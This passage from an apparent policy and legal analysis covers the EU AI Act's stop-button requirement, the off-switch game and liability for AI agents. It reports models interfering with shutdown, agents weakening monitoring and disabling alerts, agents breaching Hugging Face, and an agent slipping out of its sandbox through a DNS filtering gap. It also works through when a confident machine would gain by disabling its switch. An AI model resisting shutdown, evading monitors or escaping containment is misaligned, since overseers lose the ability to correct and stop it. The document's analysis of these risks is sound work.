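The clause's image of a stop button comes from the emergency stop on industrial machines. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive requires most machines to have one. The device must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The Directive treats the emergency stop as a back-up to guards and other protective measures, not a substitute for them.

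The AI Act does not define a "safe state", and the right one depends on what the system does. On a metal press, the ram must stop and stay where it is. Cutting the power alone could let it fall, so the press also needs a brake.

Stopping a credit-scoring tool can hurt people, even though the tool controls no machinery. Suppose a bank switches off a faulty tool with 300 applications in the queue. If the bank's other software treats a missing score as zero, that software will reject all 300 applicants. In a safe state, the applications would wait for a human, and the bank would know which scores the tool had produced since the fault began.

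An agent is harder to stop safely when it is halfway through a chain of actions. For example, a recruitment agent running on Plover might have to move 40 interviews to another week. If it cancels all the old appointments before booking new ones, and a recruiter stops it after 15 bookings, 25 applicants are left without an interview. The provider could avoid this by having the agent book each new appointment before it cancels the old one. But some steps can't be undone, such as sending an email that an applicant has already read.

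One solution is to let the agent finish or reverse its current task before it halts. Machine builders similarly keep a motor powered until it has braked. Unlike a brake, however, an orderly stop depends on the agent's judgement, because the agent has to tidy up and then actually stop. If people are stopping it because they no longer trust it, an immediate cut-off from outside is safer, even if someone then has to telephone 25 applicants.

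AESIA therefore combines immediate deactivation with a business continuity plan, so the work can go on without the system. In its example of an insulin system, the patient still needs insulin if someone switches the system off, so the doctor must have another way to set the dose.

### What has to go right

A stop button helps only under three conditions:

- a human notices the problem in time;
- the command reaches every running copy;
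- the system does not act to prevent the stop.

People can miss even dramatic events. OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A flawed ranking of job applicants is much harder to notice than a breach, so a recruiter may never have a reason to press the stop button.

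The number of copies matters less for a single product than for a model. Article 14 concerns the high-risk system, so the French retailer from the earlier examples needs to be able to stop its own ranking tool, but not the thousands of other products that run on Plover. Stopping all of them would be a much bigger task for Plover's developer, Arden. Stan (2026), citing Bloomberg in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that large models run across data centres around the world to avoid single points of failure, and that a developer may not control all of these data centres. This redundancy makes a model harder to shut down.

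Article 14 does not mention systems that resist interruption, but a provider whose system can disable its own stop button has probably breached point (e).

### The off-switch game

A machine with no instinct for survival may still resist being shut down if it has a task, because it cannot finish the task once someone has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model of this problem to examine when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

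The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but does not know exactly what that is, because the human cannot write down her preferences completely. It has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

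Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who always judges rightly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is the better choice for the robot because the human blocks bad actions and allows good ones. Her decision gives the robot information it lacked, so it has a reason to keep the switch working even though it thinks the action is probably good. This holds only if her decision is related to the action's value. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by deferring to her.

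Real people make mistakes. If the human judges wrongly with probability *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring then yields

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This is better than acting, which yields 2, only while *e* is below 0.4, the probability that the action is bad. In general, when gains and losses are equal, a robot that expects its action to do more good than harm should defer only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad. A robot that is 99% confident its action is good should therefore act without waiting, even for a human who errs in only 2% of cases.

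The mammography experiment described earlier gives a rough idea of what these numbers could mean for trained people. If an overseer allowed 82% of good actions and stopped 46% of bad ones, matching the very experienced radiologists' rates, deferring would yield 2.76, slightly more than acting. At the beginners' rates of 80% and 20%, deferring would yield only 1.6, and the robot would do better to ignore the overseer. Reading a mammogram is a different task from deciding whether to stop a machine, but the comparison suggests that competent overseers not only catch errors but also make accepting interruption a better choice for a machine of this kind.

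The result changes if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting then yields 10 and deferring yields 10 − 10*e*. If the human never makes mistakes, the two options are equal. Otherwise, the robot does better to disable the switch because, by its estimate, every attempt to stop it is a mistake. This is especially dangerous when the robot is wrong, since that is when people most need the switch.

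Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should not always obey. They say it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. Making a machine as uncertain as possible would make it safe to interrupt but not very useful. In their model, this trade-off becomes sharper as the machine has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for agents because they can choose among a great many.

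### Objections to the model

To get exact formulas for a human who makes mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human errors become rarer, in one particular way, as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that these assumptions are typically unrealistic and works out what the robot will do for any pattern of belief and error. The objection is fair, but it mostly affects the formulas. The worked example above needs neither assumption, and neither does the central result that an uncertain machine has a reason to defer to a human who judges well.

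Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is more serious for real agents. In their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by waiting for her decision. If it had other sources, as an agent with access to a company's email does, it might disable the switch, look up the information and decide for itself.

The game also works best if the human can see what matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends it to cases where she cannot see everything. A machine that has information she lacks may predict that she will stop a good action for reasons that look sensible to her, which is as bad for the machine's objective as an error. Better information for overseers, which Article 14 already requires, could therefore also reduce a machine's reason to resist them.

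All of this assumes a machine whose only aim is to benefit the human. Developers cannot simply give a language model that aim, and they have no reliable way to confirm that a model has it. The game shows what would make such a machine accept interruption, but not whether Plover is such a machine.

### What tests have found

Since 2025, tests have found that some models interfere with their own shutdown. Palisade Research, a company that tests AI for dangerous capabilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes did this even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, according to Antena 3's *Cercetatorii susțin ca Chatgpt o3 a ocolit oprirea sa într-un test controlat*.

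Some people see such results as early evidence that models resist control. Others think the models were only finishing the task that training had rewarded them for, or following conflicting instructions. The tests also ran without all the safeguards of the consumer version of ChatGPT, so they may be a poor guide to how often the problem would occur there. The reason a system doesn't stop makes little difference to an engineer who needs it to stop immediately, but it affects the choice of remedy, since clearer instructions might solve a misunderstanding but not a tendency to resist.

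A system can also defeat a stop button by keeping people from noticing that they should use it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company had no satisfying explanation yet and was assessing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring more broadly.

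### The failed automatic stop of 20 September 2026

A stop can also fail when the system does not resist it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the internet, and an automatic stop that should have ended the run did not work. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's report at length.

The agent had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it looked for another way out of the closed environment. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent questions through it to a public chatbot. In one test, it asked for the capital of France and received the answer "Paris". It then sent 18 more questions, most containing clues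 from the task.

OpenAI's monitoring worked fairly well. According to Stan, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the run continued. OpenAI wrote that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

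Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes this as the failure of an automated kill switch. Neither OpenAI's published account nor the press reports describe the agent resisting an attempt to shut it down, although the phrase could suggest that it did. The agent got around the network restrictions, and then a safeguard and the people behind it failed to stop the run.

The event therefore shows a fourth condition for a working stop button, which is that somebody must know it is their job to press it. A human noticed the problem within minutes, but nobody decided to use the manual stop until later. It worked once staff used it.

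OpenAI already had a rule that should have forced a halt. In August, it had announced that it would halt a flagged process if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If the rule covered this run, the agent had about five times as long as the rule allowed.

The agent's training had not prevented the behaviour either, although OpenAI said the reward signal "already correctly penalised" it. The company permanently stopped training that model, added blocking controls at two independent layers, and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had tested the changes. This was its second pause in two months. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements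 OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

Point (e) would not have applied to this run even if it had been in force, because a model in training is not a high-risk system in use.

### Shutdown duties for models

California nearly adopted a shutdown duty for models two years earlier. SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before they began training. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and stopping the operation of the model and its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. Developers would also have had to describe when they would carry out a shutdown and take into account the risk that it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

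The wording about control excluded copies that other people had downloaded and were running. This was reasonable, since a developer cannot switch off a stranger's computer, but it meant that a "full" shutdown would not stop every copy. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than on how risky their use was.

SB 53, the law he signed a year later, does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. It does require a large developer's framework to describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents, and a sensible framework would include shutting a model down.

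Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess the risk of losing the ability to shut a model down, but the Code does not prescribe a shutdown mechanism or how quickly it must work. Arden could comply by showing that it has limited the risk in other ways.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would go further by requiring certain companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off its users and shut it down. It would cover AI that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company also offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

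After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day. When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider less drastic measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving its work to an earlier version. This last option is the bill's closest equivalent to Article 14's "safe state", and it would matter a great deal to a hospital that relied on the model.

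The bill also explicitly addresses resistance to shutdown. Incidents that can trigger an order include sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the AI down, and the AI concealing its capabilities, intentions or actions from a shutdown mechanism. Neither counts if it happens in structured testing.

| Rule or proposal | What it requires people to be able to stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
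| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | One high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| California SB 1047 | Training, the model and its derivatives, if the developer controls them | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| EU Code of Practice | Nothing specific; signatories must assess the risk of losing the ability to shut a model down | Voluntary, available since July 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The model's outputs, its users' access and the model itself | Bill introduced in July 2026 |

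SB 1047 would have fit the September event best, because its definition expressly included training. The AI Kill Switch Act refers to technology that a company makes available to others, so it is doubtful that the Act would cover a model still in training. An order from the Secretary would also come too late for an event that lasts two and a half hours, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred and consult two other officials.

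A rival bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the switch with the companies. They can react faster than a government department, but they lose money when they use it. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in September, according to Stan.

On 18 September, two days before OpenAI's automatic stop failed, Newsom signed an executive order to advance a kill switch for frontier models in California. Fladgate reports that an expert group had two months to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The order also requires officials to check regularly that the switch works. These checks would be most useful if they tested staff as well as software, for example through unannounced drills that give someone 30 minutes to decide whether to end a valuable training run.

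## Dividing responsibility between model providers, system providers and deployers

The AI Act gives the French retailer, Arden and the Dutch firm separate duties, and each company needs information from the others to fulfil its own. The retailer can switch off its recruitment tool but cannot retrain Plover, the model inside it. Arden can retrain Plover but does not know what the retailer looks for in a store manager. The Dutch firm decides what the tool uses the model for and what recruiters see on the screen.

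### What each company has to tell the others

*Article 53* (European Commission edition) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. Under point (1)(b), the documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act. It must also contain the items in Annex XII. The first items listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* are the model's intended tasks, the types of system it can be built into and the acceptable use policies.

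If Arden knows that Plover tends to give false explanations of its own output, that is a limitation in any ordinary sense, and Arden should tell the Dutch firm about it. But Article 53 also protects trade secrets, so Arden could argue for withholding details. The Dutch firm may therefore know much less about Plover than the AI Office, which receives the full Model Report if Arden has signed the Code of Practice.

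The Dutch firm passes on what the retailer needs to know through its instructions for use. The duty in Article 53(1)(b) is owed only to companies that build systems, so it gives the retailer no right to see Arden's documentation.

Article 26, in the European Commission's edition, also requires the retailer to report relevant findings from its monitoring back to the system's provider. After a serious incident, the retailer must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The article does not mention the model's developer. If the recruiters discover that Plover invents qualifications, the Dutch firm may correct its own tool while a hundred other products keep the same fault.

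A contract could close this gap. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's edition, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with every company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for the system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added AI models to this list, and Legal 500 notes that a breach can now lead to a fine. Technical access could help the Dutch firm more than any document, because the firm could then test how Plover behaves when ranking applicants. The firm could also promise in the agreement to report faults to Arden, although the article doesn't require this.

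The rule on written agreements fits poorly with models that anyone can download. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components but expressly excludes general-purpose models from this exemption. Read literally, it requires a developer that publishes its model's weights to have a written agreement with every company that uses them in a high-risk system, including companies it does not know about. Article 53, by contrast, exempts developers of open-source models from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

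Arden has owed the Dutch firm documentation since August 2025, or will owe it as soon as it releases Plover. The duty to sign an agreement takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, which is December 2027 for recruitment tools. Until then, the Dutch firm has to negotiate for access without being able to rely on that duty.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

A company that buys a system can take on the provider's duties without building anything. Article 25(1) describes three ways this happens. Under one, the retailer would become the provider of the recruitment tool if it put its own name on the tool, for example to offer it to its franchisees, although the two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently. Under another, it would become the provider if it substantially modified the tool, which could include retraining it on the retailer's past hiring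 decisions.

The third way to become a provider, which is easier to overlook, is to change a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If the Polish logistics company starts using Arden's office agent, which was sold for email and travel bookings, to rank applicants for driving jobs, it has arguably given the agent a new purpose. It must then meet the duties of a provider, including risk management and a design that people can oversee, even though it has never seen the software's inner workings.

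Arden then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it normally has to help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, Article 25(2) has listed what this help includes: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. Arden doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system, so most developers of general office software have an obvious reason to specify this.

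This exception is fair to a developer that never wanted its product used for hiring, but it leaves the logistics company with duties it probably can't fulfil. In practice, this should lead the company to stop ranking drivers with the agent. But if Arden's advertising promotes the agent for recruitment, the disclaimer will probably fail under the Commission's draft guidelines, and Arden would have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

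### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

The Dutch firm will probably fine-tune Plover by training it further on the firm's own examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model. In a passage quoted by PYMNTS, the Commission says this happens only if there is "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

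The guidelines use computing power as an indication of such a change. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modification must take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, a fixed threshold applies instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as a third of 10^25 operations for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

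Training Plover took 2 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25. If the Dutch firm uses 10^21 operations, it stays below the threshold by a factor of more than 60,000 and remains only the provider of its system. If Arden kept its figure secret, a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 would apply instead, one-twentieth as high. A company that used 10^25 operations to modify Plover would then count as a model provider, but it would not if Arden published the figure.

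Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that even a company above the threshold has duties only for its modification. Arden remains responsible for the original model. In *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models and that a small modification should not unduly burden them with all the obligations.

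That is a good reason to spare them paperwork, but for control, the amount of computing power used in training is a poor guide to what the model learned. A short run might be enough to teach Plover to act without asking for confirmation. The threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still treat this as a significant change in systemic risk. But a company that only checks its computing power against the threshold will conclude that it has no duties for the model, and Arden tested the version before the change. If the system isn't high-risk either, possibly nobody has to assess how the modified model behaves.

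### Arguments for each end of the chain

Lawyers and economists often argue that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The main argument for putting the duty on the developer is that only the developer can change the model's tendencies or test them properly. If 10,000 customers each had to test Plover for deception, they would repeat one another's work, and most would do it badly.

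The main argument for making the deployer responsible is that only the deployer sets the agent's permissions and knows the context. Arden doesn't know whether a customer has given the agent the password to the company's bank account, or whether somebody checks each payment. These differences can make the same model harmless at one company and dangerous at another.

The word "only" is too strong in both arguments. Companies that fine-tune a model can also change its tendencies, and OpenAI's finding about the software around ChatGPT suggests that a system provider can greatly reduce harmful behaviour without changing the model. A system provider can also set safe permissions from the start, for example by selling the agent with payments switched off. Because system providers share some of the powers of both model providers and deployers, it is sensible to give them duties on default settings.

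### A comparison of costs

Suppose 10,000 companies use agents running on Plover, and the agents sometimes take actions that nobody authorised. The companies' total expected loss is €10 million a year, or €1,000 each. Arden could retrain Plover for €3 million a year and remove 90% of the loss. Alternatively, each company could monitor its own agent for €2,000 a year, which would remove 60% of its loss.

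Suppose instead that the same total loss falls entirely on 100 companies that let their agents make payments. Restricting the agents' permissions, for instance with a daily limit, would cost each company €2,000 and remove 80% of the loss. Arden's fix would still cost €3 million and remove 90%.

| Where the loss falls | Measure | Cost (€ million) | Remaining loss (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
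| All 10,000 companies | None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| | Arden retrains Plover | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| | Every company monitors its agent | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 100 companies that allow payments | None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| | Arden retrains Plover | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| | The 100 restrict permissions | 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 |

When everyone shares the loss, Arden's fix is clearly best. A duty to monitor would be worse than doing nothing, because each company would spend €2,000 to avoid a loss of €600. Monitoring would be worth its cost only if the expected loss exceeded about €3,300 per company.

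When the loss is concentrated in 100 companies, each faces an expected loss of €100,000 and can avoid €80,000 of it by spending €2,000 to restrict permissions. This is cheaper overall than retraining, even though retraining prevents more harm. Monitoring would also be worthwhile, since it would prevent losses of €6 million for €0.2 million. It was expensive in the first case because 10,000 companies had to do it, most of them with little at stake.

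The comparison supports placing a duty on the developer for faults that affect all its customers, and on the deployer for risks that come from what a few customers allow. Duties to share information matter partly because the 100 companies can set sensible limits only if they know that Plover sometimes makes payments without authorisation.

But the calculation assumes that the companies using the agents suffer the losses themselves. A rejected applicant's or hacked outsider's losses don't appear in the company's accounts, so the company may decline to spend even €2,000 to prevent a much larger loss to someone else.

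Very different dangers can also have the same expected loss. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that Plover causes €10 billion in damage comes to the same €10 million a year, but hardly any customer could pay for such an accident. Loss-of-control rules mostly address dangers of this kind, some of which would also kill people. For these dangers, the measure that is cheapest on average may leave too much risk.

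The 90% figure is the least certain. If retraining removed only 30% of the loss, Arden's fix would just break even. Anthropic's experience with its own tests shows how easily a developer can misjudge its model. A failed fix would also affect all 10,000 companies at once, whereas a payment limit set too high at one company mainly harms that company.

Finally, the measure that is best overall may not be best for Arden. Retraining would save its customers €9 million in the first case, but Arden would spend €3 million and might get nothing back. It could charge each customer another €300 a year if customers believed the fix worked. Otherwise, it has a financial reason to act only if it bears more than a third of the losses. That depends largely on civil liability and contracts.

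### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Member states must turn it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

Under the directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Software now counts as a product, even when the supplier runs it in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

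A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. If a provider sells a high-risk medical system that doctors cannot effectively oversee, an injured patient could therefore argue that the breach of Article 14 of the AI Act makes the system defective.

According to the European Parliament's summary, the manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the product's manufacturer controlled the component's integration and the component made the product defective. A model could be such a component, so a patient might be able to sue Arden as well as the company that built the medical system on Plover. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market also counts as its manufacturer. A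 hospital that only uses the system does not count as a manufacturer, but it may be liable for negligence under national law.

Patients would struggle to prove a defect in a model they cannot examine. The directive therefore lets courts order defendants to disclose evidence, and courts can presume a defect if a defendant refuses. Germany's new act, published on 27 October 2026, went further than its government had planned. German courts can also order disclosure from suppliers who are not party to the case, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A court hearing a claim against the medical company could order Arden to produce its test results. But Arden could refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the court could not presume a defect from the refusal of a company that is not a party to the case. A patient in Germany may therefore do better to sue Arden directly.

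Other countries are less advanced. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in October that Spain was still at an early stage.

The directive's greatest limitation is the range of damage it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and they can claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they did not use professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover purely financial losses. It would help a diabetic who receives the wrong dose of insulin from a defective system, or a family whose photographs an agent deletes. It would not compensate an applicant for the salary of a job she should have got, or the logistics company for money its agent paid to a fraudster.

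### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some of the remaining claims, those that depend on fault, easier to prove. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 but later withdrew it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that a fault had caused the damage. Claimants would still have had to prove the rest of their case under national law.

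The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice to 6 October 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a speech in Paris by US Vice President JD Vance criticising European regulation of AI, but adds that the proposal's prospects had not been good before that. Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

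Italy has since adopted similar tools on its own. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree in force since 30 September 2026 that gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk system if this endangers life, public safety or individual safety. An applicant's chances of winning a claim over the same recruitment tool may therefore depend on whether she lives in Italy.

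The agent incidents of 2026 have reopened the debate in Brussels. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that some members of the European Parliament see legislative gaps, because neither citizens nor businesses are fully protected when a large developer's experiments cause harm. In an October plenary debate, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

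Kokalari has a point if the aim is to prevent harm, since much of the AI Act does not yet apply and more rules would add to the costs of companies still preparing for it. But a fine under the Act does not compensate the victim. A company whose servers an agent has broken into still has to find a basis for its claim in national law, which differs between countries. The argument for a new directive is therefore stronger on compensation than on prevention, and strongest for businesses and financial losses, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

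### Who pays under the contract

When the law does not cover a loss, who bears it often depends on the contract. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer has paid over a certain period. Suppose Arden caps its liability at one year's fees, and the medical company that builds on Plover pays Arden €80,000 a year. If a fault in Plover injures patients and the company has to pay them €2 million, it may recover only €80,000 from Arden under the contract.

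The cap does not bind the patients. According to ActuIA, a company cannot rely on a contract clause against someone with a claim under the Product Liability Directive. If Plover counts as a defective component, the patients can claim directly from Arden.

Customers have less protection against purely financial losses. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA. Like model developers, the bank has an interest in leaving such losses with its customers. A customer could try to recover the money from the agent's seller, but the seller's terms may exclude such claims.

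Such terms can be reasonable. In the second case of the cost comparison, leaving the losses with the 100 companies that allow payments gives them a reason to set a limit, which is the cheapest solution. In the first case, the same clause does harm, because it removes Arden's reason to retrain Plover and the customers can do little about the problem. A fairer contract would leave the customer with losses from permissions it chose and the developer with losses from faults it knew about and didn't disclose. The written agreement under Article 25(4) would help prove the second kind of loss, since it records what the developer had to tell its customer.

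### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm from its rogue systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

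LASST bases its case on California's unfair competition and anti-hacking laws. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. The second allegation may matter more, because a court can examine what people at OpenAI knew without deciding whether software can know anything.

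The complaint also cites AB 316, a 2025 California law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. LASST still has to prove that OpenAI broke the law. It must also show that it has the right to sue, which it bases on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack.

The case is unlikely to settle who pays, since LASST seeks an injunction against further unauthorised access and no damages. Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in, is not a party. Non-profits filed a second suit on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic and three other developers, seeking to freeze the development of advanced AI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026).

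Neither suit is a good test of how to divide responsibility between companies, because OpenAI developed the models, set up the agents and ran them itself. If the logistics company's agent broke into a competitor's server, a court would have to consider how Arden trained the model, what tools Arden built into the agent and which passwords the logistics company gave it.

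## AI agents whose uses are not classed as high-risk

The Dutch firm's recruitment tool can only rank job applicants. The office agent at the Polish logistics company can send emails in the company's name, delete files and, if somebody gives it the password, pay invoices. From December 2027 the AI Act will require human oversight of the recruitment tool but usually not of the agent, because a system's class depends on its intended purpose rather than the actions it can take.

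### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act covers AI in certain regulated products and the uses in Annex III. It covers AI in a product only if the product has to pass an assessment by an outside body. The Annex III uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

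Only specific uses within these areas are high-risk, and the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat the list as exhaustive. For example, a system that scores a lorry driver for a €500 overdraft is high-risk because Annex III covers the creditworthiness of natural persons. A system that scores the driver's employer for a €5 million loan is not high-risk, as long as it doesn't evaluate anyone's personal finances, even though a refusal could lead to 200 people losing their jobs.

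According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), this classification rests on an abstract assessment of risk by the legislator and the Commission. They judged kinds of use in advance, so the duties apply to a recruitment tool even if nobody has shown that the particular tool is dangerous. Showing that a particular office agent is dangerous doesn't bring it under those duties.

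Article 6(3) takes some Annex III systems out of the class again, on the theory that they do not materially influence decisions. A provider can rely on this exception if its system does any one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade the child would enter;
- improves the result of work that a human has already finished, for example by making a text clearer without changing its conclusion;
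- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the human's assessment without proper human review;
- prepares an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

The provider itself judges whether its system meets the conditions for not being classed as high-risk, but under the draft guidelines it must read those conditions narrowly. A program that files visa documents under fixed headings may qualify, but not if it also marks them as "useful" or "less useful".

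A provider also can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a task among several agents. Suppose one agent downloads job applications, another copies each applicant's work history into a spreadsheet and a third recommends whom to interview. The guidelines treat linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so the whole chain is high-risk, even though downloading and copying look procedural.

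### Why the office agent usually falls outside

Annex III doesn't mention writing code, browsing the web, answering email, booking travel or running a shop. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine, setting the prices and ordering the stock. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These losses were trivial, but an agent with the same judgement and a budget of $1 million would be no more likely to be classed as high-risk.

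Article 14 scales oversight to a system's autonomy, but only for systems that are already high-risk, so greater autonomy doesn't bring other agents under it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* notes that, for systems that aren't high-risk, the Act only encourages codes of conduct and voluntary compliance with the high-risk requirements.

Guidance for developers can blur the distinction between high-risk and other uses. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* describes an agent that reads a customer's request and issues a refund, and advises companies to plan how they will explain who could have stopped the payment. That is good advice, but refunds are not an Annex III use, so the Act's rules on logging and oversight would not normally require it.

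The logistics company does have some duties when it uses the office agent, including a duty not to use it for practices that Article 5 prohibits. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* names harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities as particularly relevant to agents. The company could breach these rules if it had the agent pressure customers with dementia into ruinous contracts. It wouldn't breach Article 5 if the agent paid the wrong invoice by mistake. The maximum fine for a breach is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500.

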